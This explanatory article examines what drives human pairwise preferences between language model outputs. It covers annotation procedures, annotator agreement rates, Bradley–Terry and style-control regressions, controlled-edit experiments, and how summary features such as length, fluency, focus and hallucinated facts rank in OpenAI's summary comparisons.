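# What drives human pairwise preferences between language model outputs: length, informativeness, fluency and factual consistency

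## How pairwise judgments are collected and what they record

A pairwise preference is a person's choice of the better of two outputs that answer the same prompt. The outputs come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people choosing, called annotators, may be paid labellers, volunteers on a website or professionals judging work in their own field. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these choices to train their models and to rank them against each other. It is hard to tell what drives the choices, because annotators weigh length, content, wording and truth together but report only a single verdict.

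Suppose someone asks what temperature water boils at on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A is one sentence: "About 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of its sea-level value." Answer B is 150 words long, under a bold heading. It explains vapour pressure in bullet points and adds a tip on cooking pasta at altitude, but wrongly gives the temperature as 85 °C.

An annotator who picks B may like its layout or want the longer explanation. She may have missed the error in B, or noticed it and decided that the explanation mattered more than the exact figure. In every case the dataset entry is the same, "B beats A", and nobody can recover her reason from it.

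The reason an annotator writes down after choosing a reply is weak evidence of what caused the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies and then justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected reply under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a reply about why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus, then saw a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. The justification page didn't show the replies side by side, so participants had little to check against, and 40% of them showed some awareness that something was off. Missing a swap also doesn't mean that the original choice was random.

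### From prompt to recorded choice

The basic procedure hardly varies. A prompt goes to two models, or twice to the same model, and an annotator reads both outputs without knowing which model wrote which, then picks one. Many interfaces also include an option for a tie, and some include a confidence rating.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a 9-point scale running from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) sampled 5,000 of these comparisons and found that annotators had marked the winner as "definitely" better in 30% of them and "possibly" better in 26%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and an option for pairs in which neither response was valid.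 It also asked them to justify their choice in one or two sentences.

Researchers discard much of this detail before they analyse the data. Wang and colleagues removed every pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid response. Analysts of voting sites commonly drop ties, leaving only wins and losses.

### Who does the choosing

The summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released at OpenAI are the classic example of paid labelling with written instructions. The researchers hired labellers through freelancing and labelling services, trained them on a shared set of examples, kept a chat room open for questions and fired the weakest performers. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original Reddit post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The released set contains 64,832 comparisons, and most training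 comparisons have a single label.

Anthropic used a looser process to collect its HH-RLHF dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

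Open voting sites collect judgments from visitors instead of hired labellers. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose to ask only for comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold so many strangers to one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, whereas HH-RLHF drew on 143 people by the same paper's count. The French state runs a similar site, Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extracted 137,293 decisive French-language votes from its July 2026 release. Voters on these sites write the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, which a hired labeller can only guess, but nobody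 checks whether they read the replies to the end.

Some datasets infer pairwise preferences from votes on individual texts. Reddit readers vote comments up or down, and a researcher can pair two comments under the same question and count the one with the higher total as the winner. Stanford Human Preferences, which Wang and colleagues list as the preference dataset for online forums, is built this way. Few readers will have compared those exact two comments, an early comment has longer to gather votes, and people rather than language models wrote most of the texts.

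Professional experts are expensive annotators, and the time they spend on each comparison varies widely between studies. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work, taking a median of under two minutes per pair. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on real professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Both studies record expert preferences, but the experts in *GDPval* had more time to check the work.

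Clinicians on the MOOVE platform choose between answers and also score each one for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, so their scores show some of what the choice alone leaves out. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 of these choices. The model with the highest preference score received a failing harmlessness score (−1 or lower) in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the preference ranking. These figures do not rank the models by safety, because the models did not all face the same cases. However, a dataset that recorded only which answer won would not show any of these failures.

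### From choices to scores

To turn a list of wins and losses into a ranking, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each competitor a strength $s$ and sets the chance of winning by the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. A's odds of winning, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are $e^{s_A - s_B}$. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them.

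Published rankings usually convert the strengths to a scale like the one used to rate chess players. On the scale that Zilinskas and colleagues use, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead therefore gives odds of $10^{100/400}$, or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning a vote.

The same formula is used in training, where it applies to the strengths of individual outputs. A reward model, which is a language model trained on human choices, computes these strengths. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their reward model until the summaries labellers preferred tended to score higher than the ones they rejected, then trained a summarising model to earn high scores. Both ranking and training use only the result of each comparison, not the reason for it, so if annotators picked B for its bullet points, the bullet points count as quality.

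### How often annotators agree

If two people looking at the same pair of outputs often choose differently, no property of the outputs can predict every choice. Agreement rates therefore limit how accurately any analysis of the outputs can predict preferences.

In early measurements, annotators agreed with each other on a little under three in four comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports one agreement rate for the labellers who produced its training data and a higher one for a separate group who produced none of it. Newer measurements cover more varied tasks. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged which of two service dialogues the user would find more satisfying. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) checks how far people agree about which of two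 arguments is more persuasive.

| What annotators compared | Year | How often they agreed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 2020 | 72–73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Answers to varied instructions | 2022 | 72.6%; 77.3% in the separate group | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Professional work deliverables | 2025 | 71% | *GDPval* |
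| Legal work | 2026 | 66.2%, one lawyer against the majority of the others | Yang and colleagues |
| Service dialogues | 2026 | 65.1% without ties, 47.4% with ties | *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 2026 | 56.0% | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |

Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. The 47.4% figure comes from a task with a third option, which makes accidental agreement rarer, so it is not worse than chance. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents, so their figure measures agreement about levels of quality rather than about identical texts.

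Agreement depends as much on the difficulty of the pair as on the task. In OpenAI's summary project, the least proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the closest pairs, while the best labellers agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so at least some disagreement arises because one reader notices something another misses.

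Some disagreement also comes from the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately. People who see the same strengths and faults in two answers can still weigh them differently. New annotators may also agree less with existing labels. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time.

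Some studies report agreement as a kappa coefficient, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Three raters of dementia-care dialogues in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reached 0.52, a moderate value. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 across their dataset, with 0.897 for code and 0.857 for multilingual prompts, but they computed it after keeping only the three annotations per pair that agreed best and discarding pairs whose annotations still differed widely. Their version of kappa also penalises small disagreements lightly. Much of the 0.89 comes from the filtering, so it is not comparable with the percentages above.

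The rate at which annotators agree puts a ceiling on how accurately their choices can be predicted. If annotators are interchangeable and each picks the more popular text with probability $p$ on every pair, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For agreement of 72%, $p$ is about 0.83, so someone who knew everything about the two texts could predict at most 83% of the choices. If annotators are instead unanimous on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the other 56%, they still agree 72% of the time, but the ceiling falls to 72%. The true ceiling lies between these two cases, since the spread of confidence ratings in OpenAI's data suggests a mixture of clear and doubtful pairs. For the persuasive arguments, where agreement is 56%, the ceiling is between 56% and 67%.

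Zilinskas and colleagues correctly classified 63.5% of Compar:IA votes from the identity of the two models and the formatting of their answers. Adding length and several language measures raised this to 64.2%, measured on the same votes used to fit the model. Compar:IA has no agreement rate because each voter judges a different pair. If French voters agreed about as often as OpenAI's labellers, factors these measures miss, including whether the answer was true, could account for another 8 to 19 percentage points.

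### The factors

A factor is any describable property of an output that may affect which of two outputs a person prefers. Six factors matter most here, and several are easy to confuse with one another.

*Length* is the number of characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in an answer. Answer B on Everest, at 150 words, is several times as long as answer A. *Informativeness* is how much relevant content the reader gets. If answer B repeated its explanation of vapour pressure, it would be longer but no more informative.

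A Reddit post in OpenAI's data illustrates focus and fluency. A vet assistant writes that fleas in her area have become resistant to the usual treatments, that only a drug called Comfortis has worked, and that she worries about its side effects. She adds that her boss will not listen to her. *Focus* is how closely an output keeps to the main subject, so a one-sentence summary about her boss would be accurate but poorly focused. *Fluency* is whether the text is grammatical and easy to read. The summary "Flea resist usual treatment, only Comfortis work, she worry about side effect" covers the main points but is not fluent.

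*Factual consistency* is agreement with the source text. One model wrote in its summary of the post that fleas were developing resistance to most products "(including Comfortis)", which contradicts the post. To count such errors, Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 split each summary into atomic facts (statements too small to divide further) and check each one against the source.

*Factual accuracy* is agreement with the world, regardless of the source text. The 85 °C in answer B is inaccurate, though there is no source text for it to contradict. A statement can be consistent without being accurate, or accurate without being consistent. If the vet assistant is mistaken about resistant fleas, a summary that repeats her claim is consistent but inaccurate. In an example news item that Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4, the mayor of New York is expected to seek financial aid for his son's university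 fees. The statement that he said his family would struggle with the cost fails the consistency check because the item contains no such remark, even though he may well have made it.

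## How the weight of one factor is estimated from votes

A single vote can't show which of these factors decided it, but thousands of votes can show which factors tend to go with winning. Researchers estimate this by adding the factors to the Bradley–Terry model, next to the strengths of the competing models:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f w_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in factor $f$, A minus B, and $w_f$ is the weight of that factor. In the Everest example, answer A is shorter, so $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is negative and a positive weight for length lowers A's chance of winning. Fitting the model means finding the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most probable.

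LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how the operators of Chatbot Arena applied this method, which they named style control, to their ranking in August 2024. They mainly wanted to estimate model strength without the influence of length and formatting, but the same calculation also produces the weights of those factors.

Factors are measured in different units, so their raw weights are hard to compare. One extra heading is easier to notice than one extra token in a 700-token answer, so the weight per heading could exceed the weight per token even if length mattered far more overall. Researchers therefore divide the difference in each factor by its standard deviation, which measures how widely that difference varies across the pairs in the dataset. Each weight then applies to a difference of typical size for that factor.

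Studies also differ in what they standardise. Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between the two answers' values. LMSYS first divided that difference by the sum of the two values, because a gap of 20 tokens is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a relative difference of 0.33) and trivial between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Readers therefore can't compare the two studies' weights directly.

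The formula has to include each model's strength even when only the weights are of interest. If a very capable model happens to use a lot of bold text, its many wins will link bold with winning, even if no voter cares about bold. Including the strengths accounts for the model's general success, so the weight of bold depends on whether a model does better than usual when it uses more bold than usual. This made a large difference to some factors in the Compar:IA votes. Longer sentences went with 23.7% higher win odds per standard deviation when Zilinskas and colleagues left out the model strengths, but only 2.3% higher when they included them.

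### From a weight to a chance of winning

Weights add up inside $\sigma$, so each one multiplies the win odds. A weight of 0.104 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.104} \approx 1.11$, which researchers report as win odds 11% higher. In an even contest, this raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.11 to 1, and the chance of winning from 50% to $1.11/2.11$, or 52.6%, an increase of only 2.6 percentage points. The same weight is worth about 18 points on the chess-style rating scale.

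The same weight changes the win rate less when one model is already strongly favored. A model that would win 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.11 raises its win rate to 95.5%. The effect grows with the difference in the factor, so a gap of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 1.11 twice, which raises a 50% win rate to 55.2%.

Some researchers report percentage points instead of odds. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compute the average change in predicted win rate between answers with more of a feature and answers with less of it, at equal length. Percentage points are easier to read, but they depend on how one-sided the comparisons in the dataset were.

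### When longer answers also carry more lists

Suppose 1,000 people each vote on a different pair of answers from equally strong models. In every pair, one answer is long and the other short, and exactly one, usually the long one, contains a list.

| Which answer has the list | Pairs | Long answer wins | Short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long one | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| The short one | 100 | 60 | 40 |

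A researcher who looks only at lists finds that the answer with the list won 640 votes (600 when it was long and 40 when it was short) and lost 360. Its odds of winning are therefore 1.78 to 1, so lists seem to raise the odds by 78%.

Now she adds length. Suppose being longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $L$, and having a list multiplies them by $T$. When the long answer has the list, its odds are $L \times T = 600/300 = 2$. When the short answer has the list, the long answer's odds are $L / T = 60/40 = 1.5$. Multiplying the two equations gives $L^2 = 3$, so $L$ is about 1.73 and $T$ about 1.15. Lists now raise the odds by 15% rather than 78%, and length raises them by 73%.

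That split depends heavily on the 100 pairs in which the short answer had the list. If the long answer had won 50 of them instead of 60, length and lists would each have appeared to raise the odds of winning by 41%. If it had won 70, lists would have appeared to *lower* the odds by 7%. In a sample of 100, chance can easily produce either result. If every long answer had contained a list, we could have estimated only the product, $L \times T = 2$, and any split between the two factors would have fitted the votes equally well. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. More votes help only if they include pairs in which length and lists don't go together.

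Real votes show the same shrinkage. In LMSYS's regression, the weight of lists was 0.111 when the other factors were all formatting features, and 0.031 after LMSYS added length. The corresponding increase in the odds of winning fell from 12% to 3%. The weight of length barely changed, from 0.267 alone to 0.249 with formatting. This suggests that voters cared more about length than about lists, but the weights would look the same if voters cared about something else that long answers tend to have.

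Factors don't always overlap this much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which participants scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Their regression is similar to the one above but predicts scores instead of votes. It includes a term for each model and one for each conversation, so that a generous scorer doesn't distort the weights. Seven measures of the text, such as its relevance to the prompt, explained an extra 3.1% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Five others, including length and formatting, explained an extra 3.6%. All twelve together explained an extra 6.1%, close to the sum of 6.7%, so the two groups carried mostly separate information.

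### Factors that hardly vary

A small weight can also mean that the paired answers rarely differed in that factor. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the votes can't show which values people prefer.

What a dataset can measure depends on how its creators produced the answers. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and vary in whether they engage with a question about abortion or decline it. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four answers per prompt that expressed diverse values. Those answers vary instead in content, for example in whether they mention the environment.

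Standardising makes a rare difference look even weaker. Suppose both answers are equally accurate in all but 20 of 1,000 pairs, and in those 20 exactly one answer contains a serious error. If the accurate answer wins 14 of the 20, its odds are 14 to 6, or 2.33 to 1. That suggests a strong preference, though 20 votes are too few to estimate it precisely. If the researcher codes the difference as +1, −1 or 0, its standard deviation across all 1,000 pairs is only 0.14. A difference of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds by $2.33^{0.14}$, or about 1.13, a 13% increase. The lists in the earlier example differed in every pair, so their standard deviation is 1 and standardising leaves their 15% unchanged. Lists would therefore rank above accuracy on a chart of standardised weights.

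The remedy is to report how common each difference is along with its effect. In Movva and colleagues' results for PRISM, answers that dealt directly with a question about abortion had a win rate 11 percentage points higher, but the feature occurred in only 4% of the data. (How they found such features without listing them in advance is a matter for a later section.)

### Differences between models, and quality that nobody measured

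Giving each model one strength assumes it is equally good at everything. If a model writes long, good answers about history but short, weak ones about chemistry, its long answers will win more often than its short ones. The regression will then give length a positive weight, even if voters chose the history answers only for their quality.

Comparing two answers from the same model to the same prompt removes this problem, because the model's skill in the subject is the same for both. Chen and colleagues did this with the later turns of PRISM conversations, where participants scored two samples from one model. In the opening turn, which compared different models, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. In the same-model comparisons, it scored 1.84 points higher. Differences between models may not explain the whole drop, because follow-up questions may call for shorter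 answers. Taken together, the weights from the opening turn correctly predicted the preferred sample in 54.8% of 17,908 same-model pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

One answer may be longer than another because it is more complete. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer than one that doesn't and also more likely to be good. If the regression includes length but no measure of quality, the weight of length partly reflects the value of the reasoning.

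Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, which came from the news site's own highlights. On a 7-point scale, the opening sentences averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54, but the opening sentences were also about 50% longer. A regression predicted that the opening sentences would score 5.68 if they were as long as the references, so adjusting for length removed 0.55 points of the 0.69-point lead. But longer summaries also scored higher for coverage of the article's important points, so the adjustment removed some of the credit for information that readers wanted.

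The researchers read the 20 cases in which labellers had most strongly favoured the opening sentences and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A regression on length alone would not have revealed either fault.

Measuring quality badly is nearly as misleading as not measuring it. Chen and colleagues approximated how informative and factual an answer was by counting numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. This count had almost no relation to how factual participants thought their chosen answer was, whereas length had a clear one. They also counted phrases that express caution to approximate safety. These phrases had practically no weight in the scores (0.05 points), but they had no relation to perceived safety either, so the low weight doesn't show that people don't care about safety.

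### Effects that change with the answer

The formula assumes that each additional standard deviation of a factor has the same effect on the odds, which is wrong for length. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the Compar:IA votes, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Readers may well want more after two lines, but probably have enough after a thousand words. Researchers can partly allow for this by using relative differences in length, as LMSYS did, or the logarithm of the word count, as Chen and colleagues did. Neither method can capture a point where extra length starts to put people off, because the estimated effect has the same direction at every length.

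An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Across all Compar:IA votes, code blocks had no detectable weight when estimated alongside other formatting. Split by task, they were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for requests about code and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. These figures are rough because the tasks were sorted using unvalidated keyword rules. Still, the near-zero overall weight probably doesn't mean that voters ignored code blocks.

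### Changing one thing on purpose

All these difficulties arise because nobody controlled how the answers differed. The alternative is a controlled edit, in which researchers change a single factor in an answer and ask people to choose between the original and the edited version. Both versions share the same topic, facts and author, so the change explains any consistent preference between them. Both LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. say that their regressions can't replace such an experiment.

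Formatting is the easiest factor to edit, because a program can strip the bold type from an answer without changing any words. Length is much harder to change on its own, because any added words also add detail, repetition, examples or hedging. An experiment can therefore measure the effect of padding or further detail, but not the effect of length alone.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, and the majority of three judgments decided each pair. A rewrite can change more than the intended feature. In one example, the original is a short sentence on how exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The lengthened version mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes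 a day and cortisol, and it turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification", so it is also more specific and harder to read. A preference for the longer version might therefore come from the added detail, and a preference against it from the jargon, rather than from length.

Rewriting models also make unrequested changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE*, using film reviews scored by a reward model instead of human judges. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review that began with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

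Reber and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite. This third version began with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling, and it also scored −5.6. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original. Both rewrites have the typos corrected, so the effect of the corrections cancels. To test the method, they put typos into a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. As the share grew, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, as did a plain comparison of the original reviews, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

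Bharadwaj and colleagues used this correction for their pairs, but it doesn't guarantee that the two versions differ only in the factor under study. Reber and colleagues prove that it works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the factor. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, but lengthening an answer probably doesn't, because models tend to add details when they lengthen a text and remove them when they shorten it. The details then appear only in the long version, so the estimated effect of length includes the effect of the details.

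People may also react differently to edited pairs than to ordinary ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their edited pairs with 2,500 comparisons from existing training data. When only one answer in a training data pair used list formatting, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. In the edited pairs, the link between structure and human choice was substantially stronger, while the link with jargon was weaker. The researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice when little else differs. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers asked participants to pay close attention to formatting as well as content.

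A controlled edit can therefore show that a particular change sways people when it is the main difference between two answers, but not how many votes the factor decides in practice, which also depends on how often answers differ in that way. The regression covers real prompts and the mixtures of factors that models actually produce. That is enough to predict which answers will win. It is also enough to anticipate what a reward model may learn from the votes because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. But a developer can't conclude from a regression weight that adding bold type to an otherwise unchanged answer would win more votes.

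The effect of an edit also depends on the original text. Models tend to use lists where they suit the content, so removing the list from a recipe may hurt the response more than adding one to a letter of condolence would help. Reber and colleagues estimated the effects of adding and removing a feature separately and found that they can differ substantially.

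## Which factors win in summaries of Reddit posts and news

In *DecipherPref*, Hu and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's summary comparisons with a cruder method than regression. They gave each summary a set of labels such as "long" or "fluent", then ranked the 37 labels by how strongly they tended to appear on the preferred summary. The labels cover every factor introduced earlier except factual accuracy, though they capture informativeness only roughly.

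### The summaries and their labels

The main dataset is the sample of 5,000 Reddit comparisons mentioned earlier, drawn at random from the roughly 83,800 in the validation part of OpenAI's release. Hu and colleagues built two more datasets from the scores of 1 to 7 that OpenAI's labellers had given individual summaries for overall quality. They paired summaries of the same text that had different scores and counted the higher-scoring one as the winner, which gave 2,058 pairs for Reddit posts and 1,254 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The news results therefore come from scores of individual summaries rather than direct comparisons.

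Some labels come from simple counts. The researchers sorted the summaries into quarters by length, once in tokens and once in characters. They did the same for how much of the source text a summary reused, how much it copied in unbroken runs, and how many new or complex words it contained.

GPT-4 supplied the other labels. It split each summary into atomic facts, checked them against the source, and decided whether each one concerned the source's main subject. A fact counts as hallucinated if the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Each summary got one label for its number of hallucinated facts (none, one, two or many) and another, on the same scale, for its number of off-focus facts. An extra label marked hallucinated facts that involved places, times, quantities or possession. GPT-4 also judged, yes or no, whether each summary was fluent, was clear, matched the original's style,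 and served the same purpose as the original, such as asking for advice.

The researchers checked 50 summaries by hand and found that GPT-4 had split 43 (86%) correctly. It was right about hallucinated facts 89% of the time and about focus 83%. Most splitting errors came from informal Reddit language. For example, GPT-4 found no fact in "What do?", which is how some Reddit users ask what they should do.

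### From choices to strengths

Labels that both summaries share cancel out, and each remaining label of the preferred summary counts as a win over each remaining label of the rejected one. In one of the study's examples, a computer science graduate can't find a job. One summary gives the graduation date and the places searched, while the other describes a recent graduate who is desperate and has no experience. After cancelling, the first has seven labels and the second has eight, so the labeller's single choice counts as 56 wins whichever summary they preferred.

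The Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into strengths. Each label $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$ (the $e^{s}$ of the earlier formula), and its chance of beating label $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. All labels can start out equal. A program then repeats one correction:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = p_i \times \frac{\text{matches that label } i \text{ won}}{\text{matches it should have won at the current strengths}}$$

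In each round, the program raises the strength of any label that won more often than its current strength predicts and lowers the strength of any that won less often. It then rescales the strengths to add up to 1, and it stops when they no longer change.

Take three invented labels: "clear", "long" and "false" (the summary contains a false claim). Suppose that clarity doubles a summary's odds of winning, a false claim halves them, and length makes no difference. After shared labels cancel, 90 comparisons might come out like this:

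| Labels left in the pair | Comparisons | First label wins | Second label wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear against long | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| long against false | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| clear against false | 30 | 24 | 6 |

"Clear" has won 44 of its 60 matches, "long" 30 and "false" 16. At equal strengths of 0.333, each should have won 30. The first correction raises "clear" to 0.333 × 44/30 = 0.489, leaves "long" at 0.333 and lowers "false" to 0.178. At these strengths "clear" should win 39.8 matches, still fewer than 44, so its strength rises again, to 0.535 after rescaling. The strengths settle at 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The chance that "clear" beats "false" is 0.571/(0.571 + 0.143), or 80%, which matches its 24 wins out of 30. "Long" wins as often as it loses, so its strength ends up between the other two rather than at zero.

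The 37 published strengths work the same way and add up to 1, so their average is 0.027. In the Reddit comparisons, the label for serving the same purpose as the post has a strength of 0.0742, and the label for containing many hallucinated facts has a strength of 0.0067. If only those two labels were compared, the first would win with a probability of 0.0742/(0.0742 + 0.0067), or about 92%. That figure applies only to the two labels and not to real summaries, because every summary has at least eight labels.

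### What won on Reddit and in news

These are the five strongest and five weakest labels in each of the three datasets. "Longest" and "shortest" refer to the longest and shortest 25% of summaries.

| Place | Reddit, direct choices | Reddit, from ratings | News, from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Same purpose (.0742) | Same purpose (.0915) | Longest, in tokens (.0891) |
| 2nd | Clear (.0591) | Clear (.0798) | Longest, in characters (.0875) |
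| 3rd | Same style (.0499) | Fluent (.0577) | Same style (.0873) |
| 4th | Fluent (.0428) | Second-longest quarter, in tokens (.0395) | Reuses much of the source (.0750) |
| 5th | Reuses much of the source (.0395) | Same style (.0385) | Same purpose (.0750) |
| 5th from last | Shortest, in characters (.0139) | Many hallucinated facts (.0107) | Many hallucinated facts (.0063) |
| 4th from last | Reuses very little of the source (.0130) | Two hallucinated facts (.0105) | Two off-focus facts (.0062) |
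| 3rd from last | Two off-focus facts (.0126) | Two off-focus facts (.0105) | Shortest, in tokens (.0057) |
| 2nd from last | Many off-focus facts (.0100) | Shortest, in tokens (.0101) | Shortest, in characters (.0053) |
| Weakest | Many hallucinated facts (.0067) | Shortest, in characters (.0094) | Many off-focus facts (.0034) |

On Reddit, purpose and clarity come first in both datasets. In news, length leads and fluency isn't even among the ten strongest labels.

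Part of this difference may come from OpenAI's instructions. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers who compared Reddit summaries to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to those near the top of the list. Purpose, clarity and style are three of the four strongest labels in the direct choices, so the labellers may have been following these instructions. (Style is on OpenAI's published list, although Hu and colleagues describe it as missing from the instructions.) For news, OpenAI asked labellers to put less emphasis on the flow of sentences and on matching the intent of the article. As expected, fluency and purpose rank lower in news than on Reddit. But clarity also falls, from second place to sixth, even though OpenAI didn't ask labellers to put less emphasis on it. These data can't separate the effect of the genre from that of the instructions.

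Factual consistency matters mostly when a summary has two or more hallucinated facts, a factor that is in the bottom ten in all three datasets. Having no hallucinated facts ranks only seventh in the Reddit choices and tenth in the other two datasets. A single hallucinated fact is in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten in any dataset, but a single off-focus fact is in the bottom ten in both Reddit datasets.

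One of OpenAI's examples shows how coverage can outweigh a false statement. A bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 fears that she'll burst into tears while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridesmaids. The first summary wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, but it mentions the bridesmaids. The second is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often labellers prefer the less accurate summary.

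### Are the dislikes the same everywhere?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the most favoured factors vary between tasks and genres, while the least favoured stay much the same. The lists of labels support this only weakly, because the three datasets share eight of their ten weakest labels but also six of their ten strongest.

The order and size of the dislikes vary more than the lists suggest. Dividing one strength by another gives the odds that the first label would beat the second, which makes the datasets easier to compare:

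| Odds that the first label beats the second | Reddit, direct choices | Reddit, from ratings | News, from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucinated facts against two | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| No off-focus facts against two | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Longest quarter against shortest, in characters | 2.4 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

The claim holds up well for factual consistency, since the penalty for two hallucinated facts is almost the same in all three columns. It doesn't hold for brevity, because the penalty is much larger in news. The last two columns give the fairest comparison between genres because both come from ratings. Both exclude pairs with equal scores, which probably makes the odds somewhat larger than they would be in direct choices.

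In Hu and colleagues' estimates, having many off-focus facts is at the bottom of the news ranking. A summary with none beats one with many by odds of 9.3 to 1 in news, compared with 3.8 to 1 in the Reddit choices. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that off-focus content has minimal impact in news, because the facts in a news summary usually stay on the article's subject. This explains why off-focus facts would seldom affect a choice, but it doesn't show that they matter little when they appear. If they are rare, the 9.3 to 1 estimate is based on few pairs and could be well off, but nothing in the estimates suggests that labellers forgave them.

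### Reasons to distrust the ranking

The method gives the four yes-or-no labels an advantage. There is no "not fluent" label, so the whole benefit of fluency goes into the strength of a single label. The effect of hallucinated facts is split between a higher strength for "none" and lower strengths for "two" or "many". So even if "same purpose" is stronger than "no hallucinated facts", that doesn't show that purpose matters more.

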